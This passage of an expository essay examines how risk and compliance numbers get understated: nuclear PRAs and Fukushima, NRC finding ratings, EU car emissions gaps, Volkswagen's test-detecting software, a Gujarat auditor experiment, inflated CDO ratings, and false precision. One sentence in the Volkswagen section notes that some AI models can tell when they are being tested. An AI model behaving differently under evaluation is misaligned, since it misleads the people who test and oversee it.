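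Some errors overstate the risk. Siu and colleagues note that early analysts relied on expert judgment for the frequency of initiating events, and that the experts' figures turned out to be too high. Analysts also commonly begin with pessimistic assumptions and then study more realistically only the paths that seem important. This saves work, but analysts then re-examine only the high figures. A bank's risk department can bias its value-at-risk in the same way.

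Omissions matter more as a plant's calculated risk falls. Suppose analysts have missed accidents with a combined frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. If the accidents they included add up to 1 in 10,000, the reported CDF is only about 9 percent too low. If a new design cuts the included accidents to 1 in 1,000,000 but not the missed ones, the reported CDF is too low by a factor of 11. Siu and colleagues give CDFs for new designs of between 4 in 100 million and 2 in 1 million, so even a rare omitted accident could account for most of the true risk.

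### The tsunami at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The tsunami that followed disabled 12 of its 13 backup diesel generators, and the cores of three reactors melted. Raju uses the generators to illustrate the danger of assuming independence. Even if each generator had a 1-in-10 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 of the 13 failing that year would be about 1 in 100 billion if the failures were independent.

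A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament reported in 2012 that the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. In 2008 TEPCO's own trial calculation gave a wave of more than 15 metres, while the reactor buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. The company treated this as hypothetical and asked a society of civil engineers to study the method. The commission accused TEPCO of using alternative studies and lobbying to delay action. If that is right, sincere optimism does not fully explain the low estimate of the hazard, although the disputed number was a wave height, not a CDF.

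Critics complained that no PRA had predicted the accident. Siu and colleagues reply that a PRA does not predict the future and that nobody should expect one to reproduce the exact course of an accident. They concede that methods for tsunamis are less mature than those for failures inside the plant. They also warn against drawing too much from one event, since people might have drawn different lessons if the tsunami had been much lower at Daiichi but unchanged at the nearby Fukushima Daini plant. Daini flooded, but one of its four outside power lines survived and its operators prevented core damage.

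Fukushima also exposed a weakness in the usual practice of analysing one reactor at a time. A CDF counts three reactors melting down together the same as three accidents decades apart, though simultaneous meltdowns are much harder for a plant's staff to deal with. NRC's *Scoping Estimates of Multiunit Nuclear Power Plant Site Risks* acknowledges that a complete assessment of such accidents requires a PRA of the whole site. The agency began one in 2012, covering two large reactors and their spent fuel, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission seeks public comments on risk analysis*.

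### Predicted and observed accident rates

If PRAs leave out many accidents, reactors should have accidents more often than the PRAs imply. Raju counted eight commercial reactors with significant melting of fuel by the end of 2012: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima. By then the world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, so the rate was about one such accident per 1,900 reactor-years.

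The companies hoping to build reactors in India claimed far lower rates. The French company Areva gave a CDF of 7.08 in 10 million for its design, Westinghouse gave 5.09 in 10 million, and Indian officials gave 1 in 10 million for a Russian design. At Areva's rate, the world should have had

15,247 × 0.000000708 ≈ 0.011 accidents

instead of eight. To turn this into a probability, Raju starts with no preference among possible accident rates and updates on the record. If *n* accidents have happened in *T* reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is below some very small value *r* is approximately

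(*rT*)^(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 1)!

For Areva's figure, this probability is about 5 in a trillion trillion. If the three Fukushima meltdowns count as one accident, *n* is 6 and the probability is about 3 in a billion billion. Raju finds that even if safety improved steadily over time, by up to a factor of 50, the probability is still below 1 in 10 billion.

These calculations rule out such a low accident rate for the reactors that had the accidents, but Areva and Westinghouse claimed that only for new designs. The observed rate is about 740 times Areva's figure, so by capping the improvement at a factor of 50, Raju almost assumes that the figure is wrong. The calculation therefore shows only that Areva claimed an enormous improvement with no operating record to support it, not that Areva was wrong about its new reactor.

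Siu and colleagues make a similar objection to all such comparisons. Dividing accidents by reactor-years treats reactors as interchangeable, although their designs, sites and regulators differ and owners have made many changes since the early accidents. They consider worldwide averages too coarse for decisions about a particular plant, but still see some value in the averages because a large gap between these and the PRAs should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

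A fairer test compares PRAs of existing American plants with the American record. Across 61 reactors that Siu and colleagues reviewed, CDFs ranged from about 4 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, with a median of about 1 in 20,000. The United States had one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At the median CDF, the chance of at least one would have been about 17 percent, so the record is compatible with the PRAs, but also with a rate several times higher.

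The worldwide record is harder to reconcile with a CDF of 1 in 20,000. At that rate, the chance of six or more independent accidents in 15,247 reactor-years is only about 1 in 7,000. The world's reactors as a group have almost certainly had a higher accident rate than recent American PRAs estimate for American reactors. The American plants could be safer, their PRAs could leave things out, or both.

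Near misses provide more data. Wheatley and colleagues collected precursors, events that would have damaged a core if something else had also gone wrong. They gave each one a probability that it could have ended in core damage, added these up and divided by the reactor-years:

estimated CDF = sum of the precursors' probabilities / reactor-years

For example, if 3,000 reactor-years included 100 precursors that each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending in core damage and two that each had a 1-in-10 chance, the probabilities would add up to 0.3 and the CDF would be 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

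| | Core damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| World record, Raju's eight accidents | 5.2 |
| World record, with Fukushima counted once | 3.9 |
| American record, one accident | 2.6 |
| Wheatley and colleagues' estimate for the United States since 1980 | 0.6 |
| Median of recent American PRAs | 0.5 |
| Companies' figures for new designs | 0.001 to 0.007 |

Wheatley and colleagues conclude that American plants became far safer after Three Mile Island and that the precursors support current PRAs. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probabilities for American precursors came from the NRC's PRA models. If those models leave out a way for an accident to get worse, both the precursor estimate and the CDF will be too low. For other countries, the researchers had to infer the probabilities from a rough international severity scale.

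The estimate for Japan, Korea and India shows how much a single omission could matter. It is 13.5 per 10,000 reactor-years with the events of March 2011 included and 1.4 without them, close to the figure for western Europe. An analyst using the same method in 2010 would have missed about 90 percent of the higher figure.

### Whether operators lower the number on purpose

Most of the evidence so far fits honest error at least as well as gaming. Owners and regulators often made the same assumptions, and nobody could easily have checked them. The best place to look for gaming is in cases where an operator and the NRC both calculate the risk from the same fault, because only the operator benefits from a low figure.

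When inspectors find a fault, the NRC estimates how much it raised the plant's CDF and rates the fault green, white, yellow or red. Each step from green towards red represents a roughly tenfold larger increase, and a worse colour can bring extra inspections. The rating depends on what could have happened. In one letter to an operator, the NRC gave a preliminary rating worse than green to an event that did no harm, because workers had restored cooling in time.

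Lochbaum (2015), in *Atomic Speedometers*, compared the two sides' figures for yellow and red findings since 2000:

| Fault | NRC's figure divided by the owner's |
|---|---|
| Standby shutdown facility at Oconee | 2 |
| Leaking steam generator tube at Indian Point 2 | 4.3 |
| Cooling valve at Browns Ferry | 4.4 or 100 (high and low cases) |
| Missing water in emergency cooling pipes at Palo Verde | 6.6 |
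| Flood protection at Arkansas Nuclear One | 6.9 |
| Electrical switch at Fort Calhoun | 7.1 |
| Dropped generator part at Arkansas Nuclear One | 12.5 and 15.6 (two reactors) |
| Flood protection at Fort Calhoun | 38 |
| Flood protection at Monticello | 40 |
| Flood protection at Watts Bar | 779 |

The NRC's figure was higher in all 12 comparisons and more than 10 times higher in six. A tenfold gap can change the colour of a finding. Lochbaum argues that disagreements this large make the NRC's thresholds for licence changes useless, because those also depend on a calculated increase in CDF. Siu and colleagues consider an increase in CDF more reliable than a total, because an error that affects the calculations both before and after a change partly cancels out. This cancellation helps when everyone uses the same model, but the operators and the NRC used different ones.

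The way Lochbaum chose the cases could produce much of the gap even if the operators did not understate their risks, because a finding becomes yellow or red only if the NRC's figure is high. Suppose 100 faults each raise a plant's CDF by 3 in a million, which should make them white. The NRC's estimate is correct for 80 of them, ten times too high for 10 and ten times too low for the other 10. Only the 10 overestimated faults become yellow. If the operators' estimates for those 10 are correct, the NRC's figure will be ten times the operator's in every case, even though nobody has gamed anything. To rule this out, a researcher would also need the green and white findings, including any where the operator's figure was higher.

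The largest gaps may also reflect honest disagreement, since three of the four biggest ratios involve flood protection, for which analysts have little data and can differ by a large factor. Such disagreement would not explain why the NRC's figure was always higher, but the way the cases were selected might. The NRC's estimates may also have been too pessimistic, and no count of accidents could show which side was right.

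An older comparison makes it less likely that the colour ratings caused the gap. In 1982 the NRC published risk estimates for 52 serious events from 1969 to 1979, and the industry made its own. Lochbaum reports that the industry's figures for the ten worst averaged 11.8 percent of the NRC's, compared with 12.7 percent for ten findings since 2000, and concludes that the gap has hardly narrowed. But the older average includes the meltdown at Three Mile Island, which both sides gave a probability of 100 percent. Without it, the industry's average falls to about 2 percent of the NRC's. The gap was therefore much larger before the colour ratings existed, which would be surprising if they were its main cause. This doesn't settle the question, because better models may have narrowed the gap while the ratings widened it. The figures are also rough, since Lochbaum gives a ratio of 2 for Palo Verde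 in 2017 but 6.6 in 2015.

Another sign of gaming would be model revisions that only ever lowered the result. American CDFs have generally fallen since the 1990s, which Siu and colleagues attribute to changes both at the plants and in the models. They don't say how much of the fall came from changes at the plants. However, they mention that some plants' CDFs rose after a revision, so at least some owners have reported unfavorable results.

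People's financial decisions can also reveal what they believe, as when German banks charged higher interest on loans that their models rated as safer. Raju applies this test to the companies that sell reactors. A 2010 Indian law made them liable for some of the damage if faulty equipment caused an accident, and total compensation was capped at about 25 billion rupees. At a CDF of 1 in 10 million, insurance against the whole amount should cost

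25,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 2,500 rupees a year

or about $40 per reactor. Yet the companies strongly resisted the law, and Raju infers that they did not believe their own numbers. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A future government could ignore the cap, and some estimates put the damage from Fukushima at $200 billion. A company could sincerely believe that an accident was very unlikely and still refuse a risk that might bankrupt it.

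All this is much weaker evidence of gaming than researchers have for banks or the Russian gas plants. Operators have a motive and wide discretion, but nobody has shown that their estimates fall when more depends on them. Researchers could test this by comparing an operator's estimate for a piece of equipment in its ordinary PRA with its estimate for the same equipment after an inspector finds a fault in it. If the second estimate was usually lower, and nothing at the plant had changed, sincere optimism would be a poor explanation.

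### American licensing in 2026

Operators of existing plants still use PRAs mainly to support requests for licence changes and to dispute the significance of inspection findings, both of which can save them money. Some NRC staff have long been uneasy about this. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear miscalculation* cites a survey from 2000 in which 60 percent of respondents expected the risk-informed approach to reduce safety margins.

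Calculated risk may come to matter more for new reactors. Many of the older rules prescribe equipment and procedures for the kinds of reactor already in use. The NRC has developed a separate set of rules, Part 53, to suit any reactor technology. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes the main difficulty as showing that a plant is safe enough without relying on the existing requirements. Summary risk metrics are one possible way to do this, and the NRC and the industry have used them as one factor in decisions for decades.

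Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, directed the NRC to modernise its rules and license reactors faster. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported on a 553-page proposal in July. In September, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) described changes that would remove requirements the agency considers outdated and make more use of risk-informed methods, for both existing and new plants. If a risk estimate replaced a fixed requirement, an operator would have more to gain from a low CDF.

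In October the NRC completed a narrower rule for companies whose designs the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorised as demonstration reactors. These companies can use that authorisation, with its analyses and test data, to support an application for a commercial licence. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that the agency will still evaluate the safety of each commercial project independently. Test data can show how often a new pump or valve fails, but a few years of running demonstration reactors is far too short to confirm a very low CDF.

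## Weak checks: vehicle emissions tests and paid auditors

Banks, forest developers and reactor operators all calculate their numbers from models and assumptions. A direct measurement leaves less room for choice, and an outside auditor can catch choices that are too favourable. But a measurement is misleading if the product behaves differently during the test than in normal use, and auditors may have an incentive to find nothing wrong.

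### The laboratory driving cycle

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union, a laboratory has to test it. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds, called a driving cycle, and instruments analyse the exhaust. Every car follows the same cycle, so the results are comparable. Since 2009, the EU has set limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, as measured in these tests. Some governments also base car taxes and subsidies on the results.

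Until 2017, laboratories tested cars on the New European Driving Cycle. It lasted just under 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration and a top speed of 120 kilometres an hour. The car stood still for almost a quarter of that time, so a system that switched the engine off at stops saved more fuel in the test than it would for most drivers. Carmakers could also start the test with a fully charged battery, so the engine didn't have to recharge it. They could then declare a figure up to 4 percent below the measured one.

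All of this was legal. *From Laboratory to Road* (2014), a report by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, notes that the test cycle was not designed to measure average fuel use. It concludes that manufacturers appeared to be exploiting flexibilities that the rules allowed, but says it is not meant to incriminate them.

Researchers measure the effect as a gap:

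gap = (road emissions − official emissions) / official emissions

*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions was 4 percent for cars registered in 2001 and about 37 percent for those registered in 2016. An unrealistic test alone would not explain this growth, because the test stayed much the same. Some of the growth may have come from more cars having equipment that the test ignored, such as air conditioning. The rest probably came from carmakers getting better at the test. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy 'gap' stabilising* reports that official emissions fell by 30 percent between 2001 and 2017, but that the growing gap cancelled about two-thirds of the improvement.

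### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen's fraud concerned a different part of the test, the limit on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and breathing problems. The software in its diesel cars recognised a test from such things as speed and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. In normal driving it made the emissions controls less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. (The EPA is the US Environmental Protection Agency.)

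On 18 September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat emissions tests. About 482,000 diesel cars sold in the United States since 2008 had the software, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A second notice that November covered larger engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit, according to ScienceBlog's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Additional Clean Air Act Violations* (2015).

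More laboratory tests would not have exposed the software. Repeating a measurement averages out random errors, but a car that recognises every test will pass every time. Suppose a car emits exactly the permitted amount when its software detects a test and 40 times as much otherwise. If the software misses one test in ten, the average reading will be

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.9 times the limit

and ten tests will have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one very high reading. A regulator in this position gains far more by making its tests slightly harder to recognise than by running more of the old ones. This is true of anything that can tell when someone is testing it, including some AI models.

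The software was discovered after researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in cars and measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all manufacturers it would add evaluations to its own tests to look for such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

Independent testing was already common in the United States. In ICCT's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, Uwe Tietge credits it with keeping growth in the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption well below Europe's. Yet Volkswagen's diesels had passed the American emissions tests since the 2009 model year. Even a tester with no ties to the carmaker can get a false result if the car's software detects the test.

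### What on-board meters show

Europe began to replace its old driving cycle in 2017 with a longer and faster one, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). Since 2021 new cars have had to carry a meter that records their fuel or electricity use and the distance they travel. Manufacturers and national authorities collect the readings, mostly when a car goes in for a service or inspection. The European Environment Agency's latest dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans.

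Because the meter runs all the time, there is no separate test for a car's software to detect. The manufacturer still supplies the meter and has to show that it is accurate, so it could falsify the readings. But that would be fraud, whereas manufacturers could often get favourable test results by using loopholes in the rules.

Díaz and colleagues used the readings from about 8 million cars to calculate the gap under the new test:

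| Year of registration | Petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids | Plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

For most cars, the new test is much more realistic than the old one had become. But plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the mains, emitted about five times their official figure in 2023.

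Official average emissions for all new cars fell by 28 percent between 2018 and 2023, while estimated road emissions fell by 15 percent. Excluding fully electric cars, the official average fell by 16 percent and estimated road emissions fell by 1 percent, so almost none of the reported improvement in cars with engines occurred on the road.

The plug-in figure depends on an assumption about how people drive. A laboratory can measure emissions with the engine running and with the battery in use, but it can't measure how often owners charge the car. The rules supply an assumed share of driving on electricity, called the utility factor. If *u* is that share and the car emits nothing when it runs on the battery, then

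official emissions = (1 − *u*) × emissions with the engine running

Suppose a car emits 160 grams per kilometre with its engine running. If the rules assume that it covers 80 percent of its distance on electricity, its official emissions are 32 grams per kilometre. If owners drive only 20 percent of the distance on electricity, it emits 128 grams, four times as much. The assumed share rises with the battery's range, so a carmaker can lower the official figure by fitting a bigger battery, even if the owner never charges it.

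That seems to be roughly what is happening. Ariadne, a German research project on the energy transition, attributes the high emissions to infrequent charging and heavy use of the engine. The newest figures are in T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, which analyses the European Environment Agency's data on 220,000 cars:

| Plug-in hybrids registered in | Official emissions (g/km) | Road emissions (g/km) |
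|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 28 | 138 |
| 2024 | 24 | 145 |

In one year, the official emissions figure fell by about 15 percent while emissions on the road rose by 5 percent. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted only 14 percent less than conventional cars. T&E campaigns for electric cars, but anyone can check its arithmetic against the agency's data.

Carmakers did not decide how often their customers would plug in, and the people who wrote the rules may have made an honest mistake about it. The EU plans to correct the assumption in 2027, but T&E reports that the carmakers' trade association wants it to cancel the correction. That position is harder to explain as an honest mistake, because meters have been recording the discrepancy since 2021. New Energy World reports an ICCT estimate that the gap for plug-in hybrids registered between 2021 and 2025 is about 100 million tonnes of carbon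 dioxide that the EU's targets do not count.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Many regulators rely on private auditors that the regulated company chooses and pays. Verifiers of carbon projects usually work this way, as do most financial auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment that changed this arrangement.

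The Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the state's pollution board. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

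Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

The incentive is easy to write down. Let *s* be the chance that an honest but unfavourable report loses the auditor a client, *V* the value of keeping the client, *q* the chance that someone re-checks the report, and *F* the penalty for a false one. A false report pays if

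*s* × *V* > *q* × *F*

Suppose the client is worth 24,000 rupees to the auditor and an honest report has a 50 percent chance of losing it. Honesty then costs the auditor 12,000 rupees on average. To deter a false report, the penalty would have to exceed 1.2 million rupees if 1 report in 100 is re-checked, but only 60,000 rupees if 1 in 5 is. If the plant cannot choose its auditor, *s* is zero, and even a small penalty is enough to deter a false report.

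The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and about half of them moved to a new system for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
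- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the same colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors there had reported only 7 percent of readings above the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59 percent above it. The auditors' figures also clustered in the range from 75 to 100 percent of the limit, where a plant complies without looking suspiciously clean:

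| Particle readings just below the limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80 percent, though some clustering below the limit remained.

Plants knew when the auditor would come, so some may have run their filters only on that day. This could explain part of the discrepancy even if the auditors reported honestly. It does not explain why the new system made such a difference, because plants under that system also knew the date. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution where the plant had not hired it, so the difference was not simply due to using different auditors.

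More accurate reports also led to less pollution. In a survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the fall was at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the way the pollution board punished violations, which gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to fear an accurate report. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

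The size of the fall is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system strongly affect the average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings are genuine, since those plants had long records of violations.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect. The changes also depend on one another. A plant that chooses its own auditor will look for a lenient one even if a central fund pays the fee, and an auditor whom nobody re-checks can collect a higher fee without doing the work.

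The bonus rewarded auditors for agreeing with the re-check. Paying them for each violation would have given them a reason to invent some. Ideally, an auditor gains by finding a real fault and loses by reporting a false one. Such a system still relies on the people who do the re-checks, and Duflo and colleagues warn that these people might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

Gujarat's pollution board approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs re-audits of the riskiest cases and pooled fees,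 so that companies do not pay their auditors directly.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade borrowers on how likely they are to default, with AAA the safest grade. The issuer of a bond usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating. Before the financial crisis, the agencies earned fees for rating collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many loans or bonds and divide the income into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, so the top one can be much safer than the loans.

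An agency used a model to decide how large the AAA tranche could be. It estimated a loss so severe that the pool had only a tiny chance of exceeding it, a calculation much like value-at-risk. If that loss was 30 percent of the pool, the lower tranches had to be large enough to absorb 30 percent, and the other 70 percent could be AAA:

largest AAA share = 1 − loss in the AAA scenario

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared one leading agency's model with the ratings it gave to 916 CDOs. Mortgage securities and similar assets backed about 40 percent of these, and most of the others contained company loans. According to their 2009 working paper, the AAA tranche was on average 12.1 percentage points larger than the model allowed, and 84 percent of the adjustments were upwards. The riskiest deals gained most:

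| CDOs, by the AAA share the model allowed | Model | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | about 85% | 85.3% |

According to the model, the safest deals could support twice as much AAA debt as the riskiest, but investors could not see most of that difference in the ratings.

The model's results were also too favorable by the agency's own standards. Before April 2007, 91 percent of the AAA tranches met only its limit for AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its published standard, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB, which is near the lowest grade many cautious investors will buy.

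A rating agency may have good reasons to depart from its model. The agencies told investors that a committee made the final decision and considered things the model left out, such as the quality of the CDO's manager. The US Securities and Exchange Commission examined more than two million emails. Standard & Poor's, one of the big three agencies, told Congress that the regulator had found no evidence that the company lowered its standards to please issuers.

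But Griffin and Tang found that the managers' experience, insurance and other protections did not explain the adjustments. Larger adjustments were also followed by more downgrades. If the committees had used good judgment, the CDOs they adjusted most should have done at least as well as the model's figures implied. By July 2009, only 37 percent of the original AAA ratings in the sample were still in place. The adjustments can't explain all of those downgrades, because the housing crash hurt deals of every kind and the model itself may have been too optimistic.

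Issuers could press for a better rating, and a sale often depended on getting AAA for the top tranche. An issuer's bank that disagreed with one agency could pay a small fee and go to another. The banks also had free copies of the agencies' software, so they could redesign a deal until it passed, much as a carmaker could prepare for a driving cycle it knew in advance.

The agencies also responded to one another. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, by Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Tang, found that an agency raised ratings above its model's output when its competitor made more lenient assumptions. Tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than tranches with only one such rating, though they should have been safer if issuers had merely picked the more generous of two honest agencies. This suggests that the agencies were lowering their standards to keep business,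 which is worse than model shopping because a second opinion no longer helps.

Nobody has assigned rating agencies at random, so the evidence that fees caused the inflated ratings is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite two comparisons that are the closest substitutes. In one, an agency's staff who monitored CDOs after the sale judged them more accurately than its staff who had rated them for the issuer. In the other, Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake, which suggests gaming.

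## False precision

A number can mislead people even if nobody has tried to improve it. False precision means stating or using a number more exactly than the evidence allows, and even an accurate number can be falsely precise. Suppose a reactor's true core damage frequency (CDF) is 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, but the evidence shows only that it is between 1 and 25 in 100,000. An analyst who reports 5.02 in 100,000 is almost exactly right, but only by luck. Another who reports "about 10, and possibly anywhere from 1 to 100" is less accurate but doesn't claim to know more than the evidence supports.

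Bias is a tendency to err in one direction. It doesn't determine how wide a range an analyst gives, so an unbiased analyst can still give one that is far too narrow. Overconfidence is a belief that one knows more than one does. It often leads to false precision, but even an analyst who is properly uncertain will produce a falsely precise number if the form has room for only one figure.

### Digits, ranges and thresholds

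The most visible sign of false precision is too many digits. Areva's figure of 7.08 in 10 million for its new reactor implies that the company could distinguish 7.08 from 7.09, a difference of about 0.1 percent. Siu and colleagues say that the uncertainties in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) "involve orders of magnitude", and advise readers to remember this when they see several significant digits. Rounding Areva's figure to 7 would make it look less like a measurement, but wouldn't make it more reliable.

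A range can also be too precise. NRC guidance separates three kinds of uncertainty in a PRA, which are parameter uncertainty (about inputs such as how often a pump fails), model uncertainty (whether the calculation represents the plant correctly), and completeness uncertainty (what the analysts left out). According to Siu and colleagues, published ranges for CDF typically cover only parameter uncertainty. Even so, in most of the full PRAs from the 1980s that they reviewed, the top of the range was nearly ten times the bottom or more. Plant owners' more recent estimates typically have no range, because the professional standard requires owners to describe the uncertainties but not to quantify them.

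Suppose two models of a plant are equally plausible. Depending on the inputs, one gives a CDF between 0.5 and 2 in 100,000, and the other gives a CDF between 5 and 20 in 100,000. An analyst who uses only the first model will report 0.5 to 2, though the second is just as likely to be right. More data on pumps would narrow both ranges without showing which model to use. When two research groups had different estimates of how often strong earthquakes would occur, a large NRC study in 1990 gave separate results for each.

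Wortman and colleagues question whether there is a constant CDF to estimate. A long-run frequency exists only if conditions become stable, but a changing climate alters how often storms occur, and engineers keep finding and correcting faults. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by asking only about the next few years, but analysts would still have to judge how far failures from decades ago apply to the plant today.

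False precision can also come from how a regulator uses a number. If CDF estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, a rule that accepts 9.9 in 100,000 and rejects 10.1 depends on a difference that nobody can detect.

### One estimate on both sides of a goal

Suppose the goal is a CDF below 10 in 100,000. An analyst's best estimate for a plant is 8 in 100,000, meaning the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower. The analyst also thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is above 80 in 100,000. Analysts often describe such uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the CDF follows a bell curve. The true figure is then as likely to be more than ten times the estimate as less than a tenth of it.

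The spread of the bell curve, σ, follows from the 95th percentile, which lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle:

σ = ln(80/8) / 1.645 ≈ 1.40

The chance that the plant misses the goal is

P(CDF > 10 in 100,000) = 1 − Φ(ln(10/8) / 1.40) ≈ 44%

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 8 × 2.66 ≈ 21 in 100,000

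| Summary of the same estimate | CDF per 100,000 reactor-years | Meets the goal of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Single most likely value (mode) | 1.1 | Yes |
| Middle value (median) | 8 | Yes |
| Average (mean) | 21 | No |
| 95th percentile | 80 | No |

The plant is the same in every row, so whether it passes depends on whether the rule uses the median or the mean. The mean is higher because a small chance of a very high CDF pulls it up. About 76 percent of the distribution lies below the mean.

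The NRC's guidelines for licence changes use the mean. Siu and colleagues admit that it has no everyday meaning, but value it because it is easy to calculate and, unlike the median, reflects the possibility of very high values. NRC staff considered adding a second test, such as the 90th percentile, but decided on the mean alone. There is good reason to prefer the mean if the aim is to limit the total number of accidents. If 100 plants had this estimate, the expected number of core damage accidents would be about 2 per century, whereas multiplying the median by 100 would suggest 0.8.

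But the mean also depends on how much uncertainty the analyst admits. In the next table the median is always 8 in 100,000.

| 95th percentile | Mean CDF per 100,000 reactor-years | Chance of exceeding the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the median | 8.7 | 30% |
| 3 times the median | 10.0 | 37% |
| 10 times the median | 21 | 44% |
| 30 times the median | 68 | 46% |

An operator with this median will pass only if it claims to know the CDF to within about a factor of three, so a rule that uses the mean rewards operators for understating their uncertainty. Using the median removes this incentive, but only by ignoring the uncertainty altogether.

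### The Reactor Safety Study

The best-documented dispute about false precision concerns the first full PRA of nuclear power plants. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, began a study to help Congress decide whether to extend a law limiting the industry's liability for accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an official named Hanauer asked at the outset, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent.

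The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took three years and cost about $4 million. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Its executive summary said that other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. A footnote explained that the comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident, so it left out later cancers.

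The summary mentioned uncertainty mainly in notes under the graphs, which said that the probabilities could be up to five times higher or lower. For a core melt, that would mean a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000. A table of individual risks listed the yearly chance of dying as 1 in 4,000 for motor accidents and 1 in 5 billion for reactor accidents, with no range for either. The first figure came from counting deaths and the second from a long chain of calculations, but they looked equally certain in the table.

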